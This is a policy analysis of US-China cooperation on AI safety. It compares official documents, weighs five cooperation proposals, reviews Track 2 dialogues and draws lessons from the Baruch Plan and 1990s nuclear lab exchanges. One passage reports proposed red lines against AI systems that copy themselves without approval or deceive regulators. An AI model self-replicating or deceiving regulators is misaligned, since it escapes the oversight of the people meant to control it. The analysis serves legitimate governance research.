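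A comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong overlap on making AI reliable, being open with users about how it works, and using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities and on testing. For instance, documents from both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but Biden's executive order addressed how much AI would add to what someone could do without it, while a Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. Overlap was weak on privacy, liability and disclosing information.

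These results are probably out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The ratings also depended on the researchers' judgement. Two of them rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't measure how consistently its members had labelled the passages.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, but Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations hard to share. Both could be right if officials discuss which dangers to test for and how thoroughly, without sharing their prompts or specialist knowledge.

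### Five proposals compared

The table compares the main proposals for cooperation, including whether a government indifferent to AI risk would accept them.

| Proposal | What the rival learns | Main cost | What others could check | Would an indifferent government accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That a model failed, and perhaps what it can do | Embarrassment and possible sanctions | Whether a warning came before the damage was known | It would sign, but might hide failures |
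| Shared test methods | How the other side looks for dangers | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Whether the other side's experts understand the methods | Yes, because it could learn for free |
| Joint work against non-state misuse | Known threats and some weak points | Little, unless it limits open models | Prosecutions and public releases of models | Often, because criminals threaten it too |
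| Published safety results | Weaknesses and some research methods | Lost sales and some competitive advantage | The results, if outsiders can use the model | Yes, if it can choose what to publish |
| Joint evaluations | Detailed knowledge of a model | Lost secrets and possible delays | The tested model, but not hidden ones | Probably only for old or minor models |

Xiao would start incident alerts with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. The two governments agreed to open a channel that month, but neither can fully check whether the other reports incidents through it. If China discovered damage from an American model before Washington reported it, China could show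 that Washington had failed to warn it, but neither country can tell how many incidents it has missed.

Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to test for dangers but not what they find. In one kind of test, people with different levels of skill try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance in a secure laboratory, with or without AI help. American and Chinese scientists could agree on laboratory security and suitable stand-ins without revealing the prompts that get the most help from a model.

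Sheehan would accept some leakage. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, though nobody can yet measure such effects that precisely. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that even mentioning a test can reveal information, because a rival that hears a developer has started testing for a particular danger may infer that the developer's models are getting close to it. An indifferent government would gladly attend these discussions but would be less willing to make its own developers run the shared tests and delay any model that failed.

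Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and agreed categories of critical infrastructure to protect, to address misuse by criminals and terrorists. Such lists require few concessions until they affect open models, which criminals can download too. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict its open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Beijing might also count political opponents as extremists and ask for help against them. The two governments could avoid this by limiting cooperation to specific acts, such as attacks on hospitals.

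The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish research on controlling AI and on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is open to the US publishing its research even if China doesn't, because safer Chinese models would protect Americans too. But RAND warns that safety research can make a rival's models more capable. Published test results are also easy to manipulate. A company that fails three of ten tests can publish only the seven it passed. If it has to announce all ten beforehand, readers will notice that three are missing.

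The British and American safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but the two countries are allies. Before the September 2026 talks, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demanded that Washington first show that its rules bind American companies, including through independent audits. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already met most of this demand. Illinois, for example, will require audits of frontier models from January 2028. Each country's auditors could begin by testing their own companies' models with the same method and exchanging the results. This would expose fewer secrets than testing by foreigners, but each government would have to trust the other's auditors. Letting foreign testers examine a leading model before release, and delaying the release if the model failed, would be the strongest signal of the five.

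### What Track 2 meetings have produced

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced some of the most demanding proposals. Wasil and Durgin quote the participants' 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a meeting in Beijing the following year, participants proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without approval or deceive regulators. Neither government has made the spending target a rule, and compliance would be hard to check because a company could count much of its ordinary work as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, could be counted as safety work, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

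The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, counts 14 rounds. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the results include parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. Members of both delegations have also written about misuse of AI by non-state actors.

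The glossaries are useful because one Chinese word covers both safety and security. The talks' influence on governments is harder to establish. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the talks helped prepare the Geneva meeting of 2024. The presidents' nuclear statement that November matched what the experts had agreed, but the United States had already adopted the policy, so the experts may have influenced only China, or neither government. Most claims about the talks' success also come from their organisers. Xiao, who recommends more of these exchanges, helps run them on the Chinese side.

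Unofficial talks can cover subjects that officials avoid. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials and other experts discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025. Researchers also work together outside such talks. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most American papers have no foreign co-author.

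One limit of these meetings is what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities have much of the knowledge, but governments make the decisions. She also says American and Chinese researchers have fewer opportunities to meet. She wants meetings held online or in third countries, so participants needn't worry that attending will make later travel harder.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

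In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect for violations. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

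Moscow saw the plan as a way to protect the American monopoly. The Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning nuclear weapons and destroying them within three months. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan at the end of December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

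The United States and the Soviet Union both had good reason to fear nuclear war, but neither would make the first large concession under the Baruch Plan. Chinese critics similarly object to the order of steps in Amodei's plan, which would restrict China first and leave cooperation for later. The Baruch Plan's failure suggests that rivals should exchange small steps at the same time. Doing so might not have saved that plan, however, since Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any effective inspection.

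The comparison fails in several ways. China has models only months behind the American ones, so it has something to offer and less reason to fear a permanent monopoly. A country can also endanger itself by building AI carelessly, so it has a reason for caution whatever its rival does. But dangerous software would be much harder for inspectors to find than a uranium plant. And Baruch offered to give up the American bombs eventually, while Washington has not offered to give up its lead in AI.

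### The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began holding workshops with Chinese nuclear scientists on how to verify arms control agreements and keep nuclear material secure. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking such material. Both countries would be safer if thieves couldn't steal Chinese uranium or plutonium, so the scientists could work together even though their governments distrusted each other.

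The exchanges ended the following year. In a report published in May 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and using scientific contacts to collect secrets. China denied the accusations. The best-known suspected leak, about the W88 warhead, dated from the 1980s, before the workshops began. Los Alamos had dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee in March, but prosecutors never proved that he had passed secrets to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised for his treatment in custody. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security, and in 2016 they opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

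Self-interest was therefore enough to start a useful exchange but not to protect it from a political scandal. AI exchanges could end the same way. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of theft, so an American who explained a test method to one of those companies could come under suspicion. Both governments could reduce this risk by approving topics beforehand and publishing as much of the material as possible.

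But suspicion would have a stronger basis in AI. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, whereas knowing how to guard plutonium doesn't help anyone design a warhead. Many leading AI experts also work for competing companies, while the nuclear scientists worked for government laboratories. However, the Americans had far more nuclear secrets to lose than to learn in the 1990s. Today they could learn from China's experience of incident reporting and model registration, which would give Washington more reason to keep an AI exchange going after an accusation.
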